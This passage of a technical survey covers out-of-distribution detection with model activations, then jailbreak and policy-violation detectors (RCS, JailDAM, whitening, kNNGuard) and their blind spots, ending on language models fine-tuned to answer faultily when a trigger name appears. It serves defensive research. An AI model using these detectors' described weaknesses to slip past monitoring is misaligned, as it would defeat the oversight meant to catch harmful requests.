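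The detectors above use activations from the input article. When they used activations from the generated summary instead, AP-OOD had a mean FPR95 of 16.3%, compared with 32.3% for Deep SVDD. Deep SVDD was better on Newsroom, at 20.7% compared with 28.2% for AP-OOD.

An ablation with β = 0, which weights every token equally, had a mean FPR95 of 58.6% on the input. Comparing the full method with this ablation overstates the effect of attention, because Mahalanobis on the same averages reached 39.7%. The fall from 39.7% to 4.7% is a fairer measure of what the method adds. The ablation probably does worse than Mahalanobis because nothing in the loss makes the learned directions differ. With plain averages and one vector per pooled value, the loss is lowest when every w_j points in the single direction of least variance, while Mahalanobis uses all directions.

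This result depends heavily on β. Mean FPR95 was 4.0% at β = 0.25, 10.9% at β = 1 and 18.2% at β = 2. For articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, it rose from 11% to 63% over the same range. Hofmann and colleagues call the main setting unsupervised because they trained AP-OOD only on ID texts, but they chose β and the number of directions by how well each version separated ID texts from C4, a large collection of web text. A developer with only ID data could not choose them this way, though general web text is easy to obtain.

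The improvement was much smaller for an English-to-French translation model trained on the WMT15 collection. AP-OOD, using the activations of the translation, had an average FPR95 of 70.4% over eight OOD sets, compared with 77.1% for perplexity computed on the model's own translation. AP-OOD accepted 88% of legal texts as in-distribution and had an AUROC of 57% on them. Entropy, a measure of how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words, had a lower FPR95 than AP-OOD on four of the eight sets. On passages from the Koran, the FPR95 was 55.0% for entropy and 80.5% for AP-OOD.

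According to Hofmann and colleagues, these simple scores work well for translation because a sentence has few correct translations, so when the model is uncertain, the input is probably unfamiliar. In summarization, a model can be uncertain even when the article is familiar, because an article has many good summaries.

### AP-OOD on a general language model

Each of those two models performs a single task. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Pythia-160M, a small general language model that predicts the next token, as current chatbots do. The ID data was the Pile, the broad collection of text the model was trained on. The table compares AP-OOD with perplexity, the best baseline on average (AUROC / FPR95, %).

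| OOD texts | Perplexity | AP-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 4Chan posts | 65.1 / 72.7 | 88.0 / 88.3 |
| Company annual reports | 48.3 / 86.9 | 68.1 / 91.5 |
| Articles on long COVID | 89.5 / 68.6 | 91.8 / 40.3 |
| Clinical notes | 85.9 / 65.2 | 86.4 / 57.4 |
| Twitter posts | 99.2 / 2.9 | 99.1 / 1.5 |
| Mean | 77.6 / 59.3 | 86.7 / 55.8 |

Mean AUROC improved by 9 points, but mean FPR95 improved by only 3.4. On 4Chan posts, AP-OOD ranked most pairs of texts correctly but accepted 88% of the OOD posts at the usual threshold, more than perplexity did. The same happened with annual reports. An operator who needs to limit false alarms would do better with AP-OOD on the medical texts but worse on these two sets. Mahalanobis on the averaged activations was clearly worse than both methods, with a mean FPR95 of 76.1%.

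Pythia-160M is tiny by current standards. Hofmann and colleagues leave large language models to future work and name some obstacles. Developers of many such models keep the training data secret, and the data are so broad that clearly OOD texts are hard to find. Training in several phases also makes it unclear which data should count as in-distribution.

AP-OOD's running time grows linearly with text length. It is slower than computing the Mahalanobis distance on averaged token embeddings, but much faster than running the summarisation model's encoder. Its pooling weights are of limited help in explaining why a text was flagged. When Hofmann and colleagues inspected summaries of OOD texts, they found it hard to trace the high scores to particular tokens.

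## Whether large frozen models still need a trained compression

Training a compression map takes time and often class labels. If the training also changes the network, as LaCL's does, the developer has a second copy of the model to maintain. A large pre-trained model might not need this training. If its activations already separate ID from OOD inputs, a developer can keep its weights frozen, run the ID inputs through it once, and fit a Mahalanobis or kNN score to the full activation vectors.

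### Frozen RoBERTa on text from other datasets

In *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (May 2023), Uppaal, Hu and Li ran nine tests comparing a frozen RoBERTa-base with copies fine-tuned on the ID data. In seven, the ID data were posts from 20 newsgroups and the OOD texts came from other datasets, such as film reviews, image captions and Larson and colleagues' out-of-scope requests. The eighth paired two sets of film reviews, IMDB (ID) and SST2 (OOD). For the ninth, they split the topics of a news collection into known and withheld groups, keeping near-duplicates such as "Arts" and "Arts & Culture" in the same group.

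The table shows five of the nine tests. The fine-tuned network learned with cross-entropy.

| ID data and OOD data (FPR95, %) | Mahalanobis: frozen | Mahalanobis: fine-tuned | kNN: frozen | kNN: fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsgroups, SST2 film reviews | 0.0 | 8.7 | 0.0 | 15.5 |
| Newsgroups, sentence pairs for logical inference | 0.0 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 41.0 |
| Newsgroups, IMDB film reviews | 1.2 | 20.6 | 1.9 | 29.2 |
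| IMDB film reviews, SST2 film reviews | 0.4 | 61.8 | 21.0 | 74.1 |
| News, withheld topics | 93.9 | 46.7 | 84.5 | 46.5 |

The frozen network detected text from other datasets almost perfectly, and fine-tuning made detection worse. Neither a supervised contrastive loss nor the margin loss of Zhou and colleagues prevented this. With the margin loss, the Mahalanobis score had an FPR95 of between 0.5% and 38.3% on the seven newsgroup tests. The largest difference was on the two sets of film reviews, a non-semantic shift that not every developer wants flagged.

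Uppaal and colleagues attribute the results to how the vectors cluster. In the frozen network, the means of the 20 newsgroups were on average only 1.5° apart, and a typical post was 4.3° from the mean of its own group. The posts therefore formed one narrow cluster, and texts from other datasets lay outside it. After fine-tuning for one pass through the training data, the group means were 91° apart and a typical post was 19.6° from its own group's mean. The ID data now covered a much larger region, and texts from other datasets fell between its clusters.

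They recommend stopping fine-tuning early, but this preserves little of the frozen network's ability to detect OOD data. With the inference sentences as OOD data, the Mahalanobis score's FPR95 rose from 0% to 22.1% in the first pass and reached 28.5% after ten. Classification accuracy rose from 79.1% after the first pass to 85.8% after the tenth. A developer who needs both classification and detection of OOD text could run the frozen and fine-tuned networks side by side, which would take roughly twice the computation.

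### New topics in the same domain

The last row of the table shows the opposite result from the others. With the Mahalanobis score, the frozen network accepted 94% of the OOD texts on withheld news topics, and its AUROC was 55.0%, close to chance. Fine-tuning raised AUROC to 87.7%. The narrow cluster that made foreign text easy to detect also contained the withheld topics.

The choice of score explains part of this failure. With kNN, the frozen network's AUROC was 81.6%, and fine-tuning raised it to 92.5%. Switching to kNN had already improved the frozen network by more than that 10.9-point gain. The paper reports identical values for cross-entropy and supervised contrastive training on all eight measures in this test, which suggests a copying error. Another type of fine-tuning gave similar results, so the conclusion probably holds.

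*How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (2023) found a similar difference between far-OOD and near-OOD detection in larger language models. Without fine-tuning, models of every size tested were near-perfect at detecting far-OOD text, but only the largest, with 65 billion parameters, was satisfactory on near-OOD text. Fine-tuning significantly improved near-OOD detection.

That paper attributes the success of cosine distance to the larger models' vectors pointing in many directions, whereas those of BERT and its relatives crowd into a narrow cone. In frozen RoBERTa, the 1.5° angle between newsgroup means corresponds to a cosine of 0.9997. Detection can still work well in such a narrow cone because only the ranking of the scores matters. The kNN score of Uppaal and colleagues, which ranks inputs by cosine, had an FPR95 of 0% on six of the seven newsgroup tests.

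### The 2026 scaling study

By May 2026, developers could choose from much stronger frozen models. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) tested 59 combinations of network and task, 51 with images and eight with text. The image networks included three generations of DINO and three sizes of the newest, DINOv3. The text models were BERT and Qwen3 language models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

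They fitted two detectors to each network's full vectors, both without class labels. One was the Mahalanobis distance from a single Gaussian, with 0.0001 added to every variance. The other, ReSCOPED, measures how the density of ID vectors changes in the neighbourhood of the input:

1. The frozen network turns an input into a vector *z*. For text, this is the average over tokens.
2. A small diffusion model, with about 8 million parameters, learns to remove Gaussian noise from the vectors of ID inputs. This also gives an estimate of s(*z*), the gradient of the log density of the noisy ID vectors, which points in the direction in which density rises fastest.
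3. ReSCOPED computes T(*z*) = ‖s(*z*)‖² / κ(*z*), where κ(*z*) = −Tr ∇s(*z*) measures the curvature of the log density.
4. It estimates how common each value of T is among ID inputs. The rarer the value, the higher the OOD score.

A Gaussian shows how T relates to the Mahalanobis score. Let the ID variance along direction j be λ_j, let a_j be the deviation from the mean, and let the noise have standard deviation σ. The noise adds σ² to every variance, so

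T = [Σ_j a_j² / (λ_j + σ²)²] / [Σ_j 1 / (λ_j + σ²)].

If every variance is 1 and the noise is negligible, T is the Mahalanobis score divided by the number of dimensions. Qwen3-4B's activations have 2,560 dimensions, so T for ID inputs would average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.028. A vector exactly at the mean has T = 0, which is very rare in so many dimensions. ReSCOPED would therefore flag it, even though its Mahalanobis score would mark it as the most familiar vector possible. When the ID data form several clusters, the gradient and curvature depend mainly on the nearest ones, so ReSCOPED can adapt to clusters without class labels.

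In the formula, noise also limits the weight of narrow directions, as shrinkage does. Barkley and colleagues chose the noise level σ using house numbers (ID) and photographs of faces (OOD), then used the same value for all tasks, including text. Across the 59 combinations, AUROC stayed near its best over a wide range of noise levels. The researchers suggest that too little noise leaves the detector sensitive to irrelevant detail, while too much removes the structure it needs.

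### Results by model size

The first table gives the image results, with the Mahalanobis score before the slash and ReSCOPED after it. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class version of ImageNet.

| ID data and OOD data (AUROC, %) | DINOv3 small | DINOv3 base | DINOv3 large |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, house numbers | 99.7 / 99.4 | 99.0 / 96.8 | 98.3 / 96.9 |
| CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 86.4 / 86.4 | 92.3 / 91.9 | 97.0 / 96.9 |
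| ImageNet-200, SSB-Hard | 71.4 / 61.7 | 79.5 / 82.9 | 86.5 / 85.5 |
| ImageNet-200, NINCO | 70.0 / 61.2 | 80.0 / 83.8 | 90.8 / 91.0 |

Larger networks were much better on the near-OOD tests in the last three rows. On ImageNet-200, the difference between the detectors' average AUROCs fell from 9.3 points to 3.7 and then to 0.5. The better detector also changed, from Mahalanobis on the small network to ReSCOPED on the base one.

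Larger or newer networks did not do better on every test. Larger networks were slightly worse at detecting house numbers. Among the base-size networks, the Mahalanobis score on CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 rose from 89.5% with the first DINO to 95.2% with DINOv2, then fell to 92.3% with DINOv3.

The text results cover Larson and colleagues' requests (which the paper calls CLINC150) and the SST film reviews with texts from other collections as OOD data.

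| ID data and OOD data (AUROC, %) | BERT | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larson requests, out-of-scope requests | 79.1 / 81.5 | 85.6 / 85.6 | 86.7 / 86.1 | 90.3 / 90.0 |
| SST film reviews, other collections | 96.5 / 80.2 | 93.9 / 76.4 | 93.4 / 87.6 | 95.1 / 94.9 |

With BERT, ReSCOPED was better on the requests and Mahalanobis was far better on the film reviews. With Qwen3-4B, the two were almost equal on both. Barkley and colleagues conclude that the choice of detector matters less as models grow. Within the Qwen3 family, the text evidence for this trend comes only from the film reviews, because the two detectors were already equal on the requests with the smallest model. On the film reviews, the difference shrank because ReSCOPED improved. The Mahalanobis score barely changed with size and was highest with BERT, the oldest model in the table.

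If the detectors perform equally well, the Mahalanobis score is the easier choice because it requires no additional network. ReSCOPED still needs little compute, training in about two minutes and adding 5.4 milliseconds per request for Qwen3-4B on one graphics card. Both can score a request before the model starts its reply, which is also useful for detecting unsafe requests.

### Frozen Qwen3 and fine-tuned BERT

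Barkley and colleagues report that the frozen language models rival or outperform methods that use fine-tuning and class labels. Their comparison only partly supports this. Qwen3-4B scored higher than the best fine-tuned BERT in their table on the requests (90.3% against 82.1%) but lower on the film reviews (95.1% against 98.1%). That BERT was fine-tuned on the ID texts without their intent labels.

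Detectors that used the intent labels have performed better on the same requests. With the Mahalanobis score, the fine-tuned networks of Podolskiy and colleagues and of Ren and colleagues both reached about 98%. In Ren and colleagues' tests, even a frozen BERT reached 92.0% with the relative Mahalanobis score, which also uses labels. The studies differ in pooling and other details, so a difference of a point or two means little, but the eight-point gap between Qwen3-4B and a much smaller fine-tuned model suggests that labels still help considerably with requests like these.

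The evidence for using frozen models is stronger for images. With CIFAR-100 as ID data and CIFAR-10 as OOD data, ReSCOPED on the frozen large DINOv3 had an AUROC of 94.3%, close to that of fine-tuned vision transformers in a 2021 study. Even this comparison involves different networks, so it does not show how much fine-tuning DINOv3 would improve detection.

### How much depends on the training recipe

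The scaling study compares only two detectors, both of which describe how the ID vectors are distributed. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, January 2026) tests 21 detectors on eight OOD sets, but only on one type of network. It uses 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet. Their training recipes differ in how they altered the images, whether they began with contrastive training, and how long they ran, among other things.

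The ranking of the detectors depended heavily on the recipe. SCALE, a detector that rescales activations, had the best average rank, but that rank was only 5.15 out of 21. An analysis of variance, which divides the variation in AUROC among its sources, gave these shares:

| Source of variation | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Type of OOD images | 34.2% |
| Combination of recipe and detector | 21.1% |
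| Recipe alone | 9.7% |
| Detector alone | 7.1% |

The remaining variance comes from other combinations and unexplained variation. The second row measures how much a detector's advantage varies between recipes. Its share of the variance is three times that of the detector alone, and rose to about a third without the near-OOD sets, on which most detectors did poorly.

Networks with higher classification accuracy did not always detect OOD inputs better. The most accurate network classified 80.9% of ImageNet photographs correctly but averaged 74.3% AUROC over all detectors and OOD sets, while a network with 77.6% accuracy averaged 89.7%.

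Some of the recipes compress the activations without shortening them. MixUp, which trains on blends of two images, and CutMix, which pastes part of one image into another, both concentrated the variance of the activations in fewer directions. Both raised classification accuracy but worsened detection for scores that rely on unusually large activations. ReAct, which clips such activations, had an FPR95 on plants and animals of 16.8% with the ordinary network, 40.5% with MixUp, 58.5% with CutMix and 88.6% with the most accurate recipe, which combines both techniques with several others.

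kNN and other scores based on distances or feature statistics were more stable, and Krumpl and colleagues recommend them for networks with advanced training recipes. A small check on four vision transformers showed the same pattern. This is compatible with the shrinking difference between Mahalanobis and ReSCOPED, because many of the less stable detectors use the classifier's outputs or reshape its activations. But it means that two detectors agreeing on DINOv3 and Qwen3 is weak evidence that the choice of detector no longer matters in general.

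### Three comparisons that are easy to confuse

A frozen model with a label-free score on the full activation differs from a typical trained compression in the network's weights, the length of the vector and the use of labels. A better result for one therefore does not show which difference caused it.

| Study | Frozen or fine-tuned network | Full or compressed activation | Score fitted with or without labels |
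|---|---|---|---|
| Uppaal and colleagues | Compared directly, for RoBERTa-base | Not compared | Compared only together with a change of score |
| Barkley and colleagues | Compared for BERT, with other details also changed | Not compared | Not compared, since neither score uses labels |
| Krumpl and colleagues | Not compared | Not compared | Compared only together with a change of score |

Only the first comparison has a reasonably clear answer. For RoBERTa-base, fine-tuning on labels worsens detection of text from other datasets but improves detection of new topics in the same domain. The experiment does not separate the effect of fine-tuning from the effect of labels, because every fine-tuned network was trained on labels.

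The kNN score uses no labels and matched the class-wise Mahalanobis score on the newsgroup tests, so scoring did not require labels there. Ren and colleagues' result with frozen BERT suggests that using labels in the score can help on harder OOD inputs, even if the labels are not used to train the network.

None of the three studies varies the length of the vector while holding the rest fixed. The larger models in the scaling study produce longer vectors, but they also have more layers and parameters. PRISM provides a closer test, in which the number of components made little difference, but it used image classifiers. In LaCL's ablation, most of the improvement came from the contrastive loss and little from compressing the layers.

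### What a trained map could still add

Frozen models already make almost no errors in detecting text from other datasets, so a trained compression map would mainly shorten the vectors. There is more room for improvement in detecting new classes within a familiar domain, but the map can only use information present in the frozen network's activations. If pre-training had discarded the feature that marks the new class, the map could not recover it, a problem known as label blindness.

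In a related experiment, Uppaal and colleagues froze RoBERTa and trained only a linear classifier on top. The classifier is in effect a small supervised compression, because it reduces each activation to one number per class. After 100 passes through the data, it classified 61% of the newsgroup posts correctly, compared with 86% after ten passes of full fine-tuning. The linear map therefore failed to recover much of the topic information that fine-tuning could extract. A non-linear map or a larger model might do better.

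A shortage of ID examples is another reason to compress, especially for large models, whose vectors are longer. The collection of requests has 15,000 training examples, almost six for each of Qwen3-4B's 2,560 dimensions. A bank with only 1,000 requests would find no variance in at least 1,561 directions. If it added 0.0001 to every variance, as Barkley and colleagues do, a deviation of 1 in any of these directions would add 10,000 to the score, and many new but ordinary requests would look extreme. The bank could use stronger shrinkage, kNN or a shorter vector, but the scaling study does not show which would work best.

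A direct test would use the same frozen model, score and OOD data throughout. For Qwen3-4B, it could compare the full 2,560-dimensional vector with PCA projections to 64, 256 and 1,024 dimensions, and with contrastive maps trained to output each of those three sizes and the full 2,560. The full-size map would measure the effect of training when the vector isn't shortened, while PCA would measure the effect of shortening it without using labels. Repeating the test with 1,000 and 15,000 ID requests would show whether any benefit of a shorter vector disappears when there is enough data to estimate the covariance well.

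## Detecting unsafe requests with compressed language-model activations

Language-model developers also use activation distances to detect unsafe requests, such as requests for help with a crime, in the hope that these lie far from ordinary requests. However, this method can miss unsafe requests that look familiar and flag harmless ones that don't.

### Unfamiliar requests and unsafe requests

Suppose the bank fits an OOD detector to a year of ordinary, harmless customer requests.

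| Request | Familiar? | Safe? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move money to my savings account | Yes | Yes | Accepted, correctly |
| Explain the result of my medical scan | No | Yes | Flagged, though harmless |
| Move my grandmother's savings to my account before she notices | Yes | No | Accepted, though harmful |
| Help me make a poison | No | No | Flagged, correctly |

The detector correctly flags the last request only because it is unusual as well as harmful. In the two middle rows, it wrongly flags an unusual but harmless request and misses an ordinary-looking harmful one.

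*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai et al., 2022) describes an early use of activation distance to detect unsafe requests. According to *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025), Bai and colleagues used outlier detection to reject "harmful or unusual requests". Their score was a simplified form of the relative Mahalanobis distance, and it worked better on larger models. Johnston and colleagues tried a version of it on their own tasks but dropped it because the plain Mahalanobis distance did better.

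*Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (Hua, Li and colleagues, 2025) measures how often a detector of this kind flags harmless inputs because they are unfamiliar. The study covers models that accept both images and text, and the detector's task is to find jailbreaks, which are inputs crafted to make a model comply with requests it would normally refuse. Hua, Li and colleagues first fitted a Mahalanobis score to the activations of LLaVA, an open model of this type, using 414 harmless inputs and no jailbreaks. It reached an AUROC of 99.4%, but the harmless test inputs came from the same collection as the 414, so recognising that collection was enough to tell them from jailbreaks.

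JailDAM, an earlier detector, trains an autoencoder on harmless inputs and flags whatever it reconstructs badly. In a harder test, where medical image questions and plain text instructions were added to the harmless inputs, its AUROC fell from 91.3% to 70.6%. For every 100 jailbreaks it caught, it wrongly flagged about 76 harmless inputs, up from about 5. Part of that increase reflects the larger number of harmless inputs in the harder test. The reconstruction errors are clearer evidence. They averaged 0.099 for familiar harmless inputs, 0.158 for jailbreaks and 0.166 for the medical questions, so by this measure the medical questions were more anomalous than the jailbreaks.

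### Choosing a layer with paired prompts

Representational Contrastive Scoring (RCS), which Hua and colleagues presented at the ACL conference in July 2026, uses harmful as well as harmless examples to choose a layer, train a compression map and compute the score.

To choose the layer, Hua and colleagues use 100 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in a pair have almost the same meaning, but only one is harmful, so a difference in topic cannot explain why their activations differ. For each layer they compute:

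- the margin, which is the width of the widest gap that a flat boundary can leave between the two groups, with some allowance for errors;
- the silhouette, which is the average of (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is a prompt's mean distance to its own group and b its mean distance to the other;
- the distance between the two group means, divided by the average distance within the groups.

For example, if a = 4 and b = 5, the silhouette is 0.2. They rescale each measure across the layers and then average the three.

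Layers 14 to 16 of LLaVA's 32 scored highest, and the ranking of layers correlated with detection performance at more than 0.8. The calculation takes under five minutes on one graphics card. With the mixed training data described below instead of paired prompts, layers 16 to 18 scored highest. A developer with only ordinary examples of both kinds would therefore have chosen nearby layers.

RCS reads the activation of the last input token, just before the model begins its reply. Averaging over all tokens instead lowered the AUROC of the Mahalanobis version from 98.6% to 73.8%, and averaging over the last five lowered it to 92.5%. Pooling hurts performance much more here than the newsgroup and banking experiments might suggest. One possible reason is that by the last token the model has processed the whole request and is about to comply or refuse, while most earlier tokens contain no information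 about harm.

### The learned projection

A three-layer neural network, with batch normalisation and dropout, then reduces LLaVA's 4,096 numbers to 256. Its training loss has two parts. The first groups inputs by the dataset they came from:

L_data = Σ_same ‖z_i − z_j‖ + Σ_different max(0, m_d − ‖z_i − z_j‖),

where the first sum runs over pairs from the same dataset and the second over pairs from different datasets. It resembles the margin loss of Zhou and colleagues, with datasets in place of classes. With m_d = 4, a pair that is 3 apart adds 3 to the loss if it comes from one dataset and 1 if it comes from two. (The paper's text describes the margin the wrong way round, as a penalty on pairs farther apart than m_d.)

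The second part separates the mean of all harmless inputs from the mean of all harmful ones:

L_sep = max(0, m_s − ‖μ_harmless − μ_harmful‖).

The total loss is L_data + 5 L_sep.

Every training dataset is either entirely harmless or entirely harmful. The network could therefore lower both parts of the loss by learning each dataset's style or format, without learning anything about harm. A test on new inputs from the same datasets would not reveal this.

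### Comparing two distances

The Mahalanobis version of RCS fits a separate mean and covariance matrix to each dataset, with shrinkage, and subtracts one distance from another:

s(z) = the minimum of D(z) over harmless datasets − the minimum of D(z) over harmful datasets,

where D is the square root of the Mahalanobis score. The kNN version divides each vector by its length and subtracts the distance to the 50th-closest harmful example from the distance to the 50th-closest harmless one. In both versions, a higher score means a request is more likely to be harmful.

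Some invented distances show how the subtraction can resolve the four cases.

| Request | Distance to harmless examples | Distance to harmful examples | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar and safe | 2 | 8 | −6 |
| Unfamiliar and safe | 9 | 12 | −3 |
| Familiar and unsafe | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Unfamiliar and unsafe | 9 | 4 | 5 |

The first column of distances cannot separate safe requests from unsafe ones, but the difference between the two distances is positive only for the unsafe requests. However, the medical question's score in the second row depends on luck, because training does not determine whether such a question will land nearer the harmless examples or the harmful ones. If its distances were 12 from the harmless examples and 9 from the harmful ones, it would score 3, more than the disguised harmful request.

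Hua and colleagues justify the subtraction with Li and colleagues' argument for ranking inputs by a ratio of densities, which a detector can estimate once it has examples of both sources. The difference of distances is a reasonable approximation for this ranking, but it can misrank requests far from both groups. Hua and colleagues therefore overstate the relationship when they describe the difference as monotonically related to the logarithm of the ratio. For two Gaussians with the same covariance, the logarithm is half the difference of the squared distances. A request at distances 2 and 1 has a log ratio of 1.5, and one at distances 10 and 9.2 has a log ratio of 7.7, but RCS gives the first request the higher score (1 against 0.8).

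### RCS on unseen types of attack

The training set has 1,000 harmless inputs from three collections and 1,000 harmful ones from three others. The test set has 1,000 harmless inputs, all from collections not used in training, and 900 harmful ones. Of the harmful test inputs, 750 also come from new collections, and the other 150 are of an attack type that Hua and colleagues removed from a training collection. Two of the test collections contain both harmless and harmful inputs, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising which collection an input came from.

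The table gives RCS averages over 20 training runs, using the layer with the highest AUROC. The threshold comes from validation examples taken from the training collections. JailDAM uses activations from CLIP rather than from the model under attack.

| Detector (%) | AUROC | Harmful inputs caught | Harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| JailDAM | 78.9 | 70.6 | 27.1 |
| JailDAM with a second autoencoder for harmful inputs | 91.5 | 93.4 | 24.4 |
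| RCS on LLaVA, Mahalanobis | 98.6 | 97.2 | 15.2 |
| RCS on LLaVA, kNN | 97.7 | 94.1 | 10.1 |
| RCS on Qwen2.5-VL, Mahalanobis | 98.1 | 98.2 | 24.2 |
| RCS on Qwen2.5-VL, kNN | 96.3 | 96.1 | 17.8 |

Adding harmful examples to JailDAM raised its AUROC by 12.6 points without changing the activations it uses. This is the clearest evidence that comparing a request with two groups of examples works better than measuring its distance from one group.

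The ranking of inputs transferred to new collections much better than the threshold did. On LLaVA, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis version varied by only 0.1 points between runs, but the share of harmless inputs it flagged had a standard deviation of 5.2 points and was 2.8% in the best run. If 1% of a service's requests were harmful, fewer than 9% of the kNN version's alarms on LLaVA would be correct. Hua and colleagues suggest setting a stricter threshold on validation data, for example one that flags under 1% of harmless inputs. But validation data from the training collections would not guarantee that rate on new kinds of harmless requests.

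Compression and scoring take about 0.03 seconds per input, less than 6% of the time LLaVA needs to process the input before replying.

### What the compression adds

Hua and colleagues also scored the full activation and PCA projections of it, with the same harmless and harmful examples.

| Vector (AUROC, %) | LLaVA, kNN | LLaVA, Mahalanobis | InternVL3, kNN | InternVL3, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
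| Full activation | 96.1 | 95.0 | 84.6 | 81.0 |
| PCA, 32 numbers | 96.0 | 95.4 | 85.0 | 85.4 |
| PCA, 256 numbers | 95.3 | 96.2 | 87.3 | 83.2 |
| Learned projection, 256 numbers | 97.7 | 98.6 | 93.0 | 95.0 |

On LLaVA, PCA barely changed the kNN score, so shortening the vector did not help by itself. The learned projection improved on the full activation by 1.6 points with kNN and 3.6 with Mahalanobis. The gains were far larger on InternVL3, another vision-language model, but those results need some caution because the paper's F1 values for InternVL3 are identical to those for LLaVA, presumably through a copying error.

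On LLaVA, compression improved accuracy with the Mahalanobis score more than it improved AUROC. Accuracy at the chosen threshold was 79.1% on the full activation, 87.7% after PCA to 256 dimensions and 91.0% after the learned projection. The full activation probably did worse because each dataset has only a few hundred examples, too few to estimate its covariance well.

The experiment does not include a 4,096-output projection trained on the same loss, so it cannot separate the effect of a shorter vector from the effect of training on harmful examples. The work on frozen models has the same limitation.

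A projection trained with a badly chosen loss can also perform worse than no projection. On LLaVA, the Mahalanobis version had an AUROC of 90.6% without L_sep and 92.4% without L_data, compared with 95.0% for the full activation. Hua and colleagues attribute the variation between runs to the size of the projection network, which has over a million parameters and is trained on 2,000 examples. Making the network smaller, or applying PCA first, either hurt performance or brought no clear gain in stability.

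### Activation whitening for company policies

A company may want its assistant to follow rules that have little to do with crime or violence, such as a limit on discounts. Rachmil, Betser and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs*, treat a reply that breaks such a rule as OOD. Their method trains no network:

1. Collect example conversations that follow the rules and read the activation of each one's last token, after the assistant's reply.
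2. Apply PCA, keep 15 components and whiten them.
3. Score a new conversation by the length of its whitened vector, which is its Mahalanobis distance within those components.
4. Choose the layer and the threshold with a small set of conversations, some of which break the rules.

The method is thus a label-free linear compression, but it still needs violations in the last step.

Rachmil and colleagues tested the whitening method on DynaBench, a benchmark of conversations with policies in 12 categories, such as transactions and information leakage. For each category they used 100 conversations that GPT-4o had written in matching pairs, one with a compliant reply and one with a violating reply. They set aside 20 for calibration and fitted the whitening to the compliant conversations among the other 80, or about 40 if the pairs stayed balanced. Forty examples vary in at most 39 directions, so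 PCA is necessary here. The 20 calibration examples are also too few to choose precisely among Llama's 32 layers.

They report F1, the harmonic mean of precision and the share of violations caught.

| Detector | F1, % |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini as a judge | 70.1 |
| DynaGuard-8B, fine-tuned on DynaBench's training data | 73.1 |
| Whitening, Llama 3.1 8B | 74.3 |
| Whitening, Qwen2.5-7B | 82.2 |

Encouragingly, a detector fitted to conversations from GPT-4o worked on a test set that people had written or selected. Increasing the data to 750 conversations per category raised Llama's F1 only modestly, to 77.7%. Using 10 to 50 components gave F1 values between 71.2% and 75.4%. The choice of language model made a larger difference than the amount of data or the number of components.

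Treating all the policies as one distribution caused the main failure. A single whitening matrix for all 12 categories gave an AUROC of 67%, compared with 84% for a separate matrix per category. Compliant sales conversations differ from compliant conversations about data protection, so a matrix fitted to both must allow for a lot of variation. In deployment, the detector assigns each new conversation to the category whose mean activation has the highest cosine similarity to it. A conversation outside the 12 categories would still be assigned to one of them, and could look like a violation only because its subject is new.

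Many violations also look entirely ordinary. In one DynaBench example, a policy tells a landscaping firm's assistant to grant discounts of up to 15% on request. A customer asks to pay $8,504 instead of $10,005, the assistant politely declines, and the benchmark marks the conversation as a violation. Nothing about the topic or wording is unusual, and the label turns on a percentage. (The discount is in fact 25 cents over the limit, so even the label is debatable.)

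### kNNGuard

kNNGuard needs still less data. Abdelfattah, Nasiri and Garraghan (2026), in *kNNGuard*, built it to detect unsafe, off-topic or adversarial prompts from a bank of 50 safe and 50 unsafe examples, with no training. Across six domains they report F1 scores equal to or better than those of fine-tuned detectors, at 2.7 times the speed of the best comparable one. Adapting it to a new domain means replacing the examples, which takes under 10 seconds once someone has collected them.

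Ronchetti (2026), in *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts*, sets out the calculation. The language model reads the prompt after an instruction that describes the task, and the detector takes the last token's activation at nine layers. At each layer it standardises every coordinate, divides the vector by its length and finds the 13 closest examples by cosine distance. Each neighbour then votes with a weight of 1/d_i:

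risk = Σ_i (y_i / d_i) / Σ_i (1 / d_i),

where d_i is the neighbour's distance and y_i is 1 for an unsafe example and 0 for a safe one. Layers that separate the two groups better count for more in the total. A second score comes from a small separate network that turns the text into a vector of 384 numbers, and the detector relies mostly on whichever score is farther from 0.5.

kNNGuard is a nearest-neighbour classifier rather than an OOD detector. Doubling every distance between the prompt and its neighbours doesn't change the risk, because the factor cancels. If eight of the 13 neighbours are unsafe and all 13 are equally far from the prompt, the risk is 8/13, or 0.62, whether they are almost identical to the prompt or unrelated to it. kNNGuard therefore doesn't flag a request for novelty alone, but its risk score also can't show when the examples are irrelevant.

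Ronchetti found that, with a bank of short prompts, the activation part of kNNGuard detected harmful content in texts of up to 256 tokens with an AUROC of 74.2%, averaged over two language models. On texts of more than 1,000 tokens, this fell to 55.4%. The last token's activations change systematically with text length, which puts long prompts in a part of the activation space where the bank has no examples. The second network's performance fell much less because it reads only the first 256 tokens, and harmful content tended to run through the whole text.

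Adding a separate bank of long examples raised the AUROC on long texts to 72.2%. Scoring the text at every 256th token and averaging the two highest scores raised it further to 82.8%. Neither remedy requires training, but the developer must know in advance that length matters and must collect another 100 examples.

### Unusual behaviour behind ordinary prompts

All these detectors work only if a harmful request, or the reply to it, leaves some trace in the activations. Johnston and colleagues tested a harder version of the problem, in which the prompt is harmless and the model quietly answers it by a faulty method. They fine-tuned the open language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when the prompt contained a name resembling "Alice", and to follow a faulty rule of thumb when it contained one resembling "Bob".

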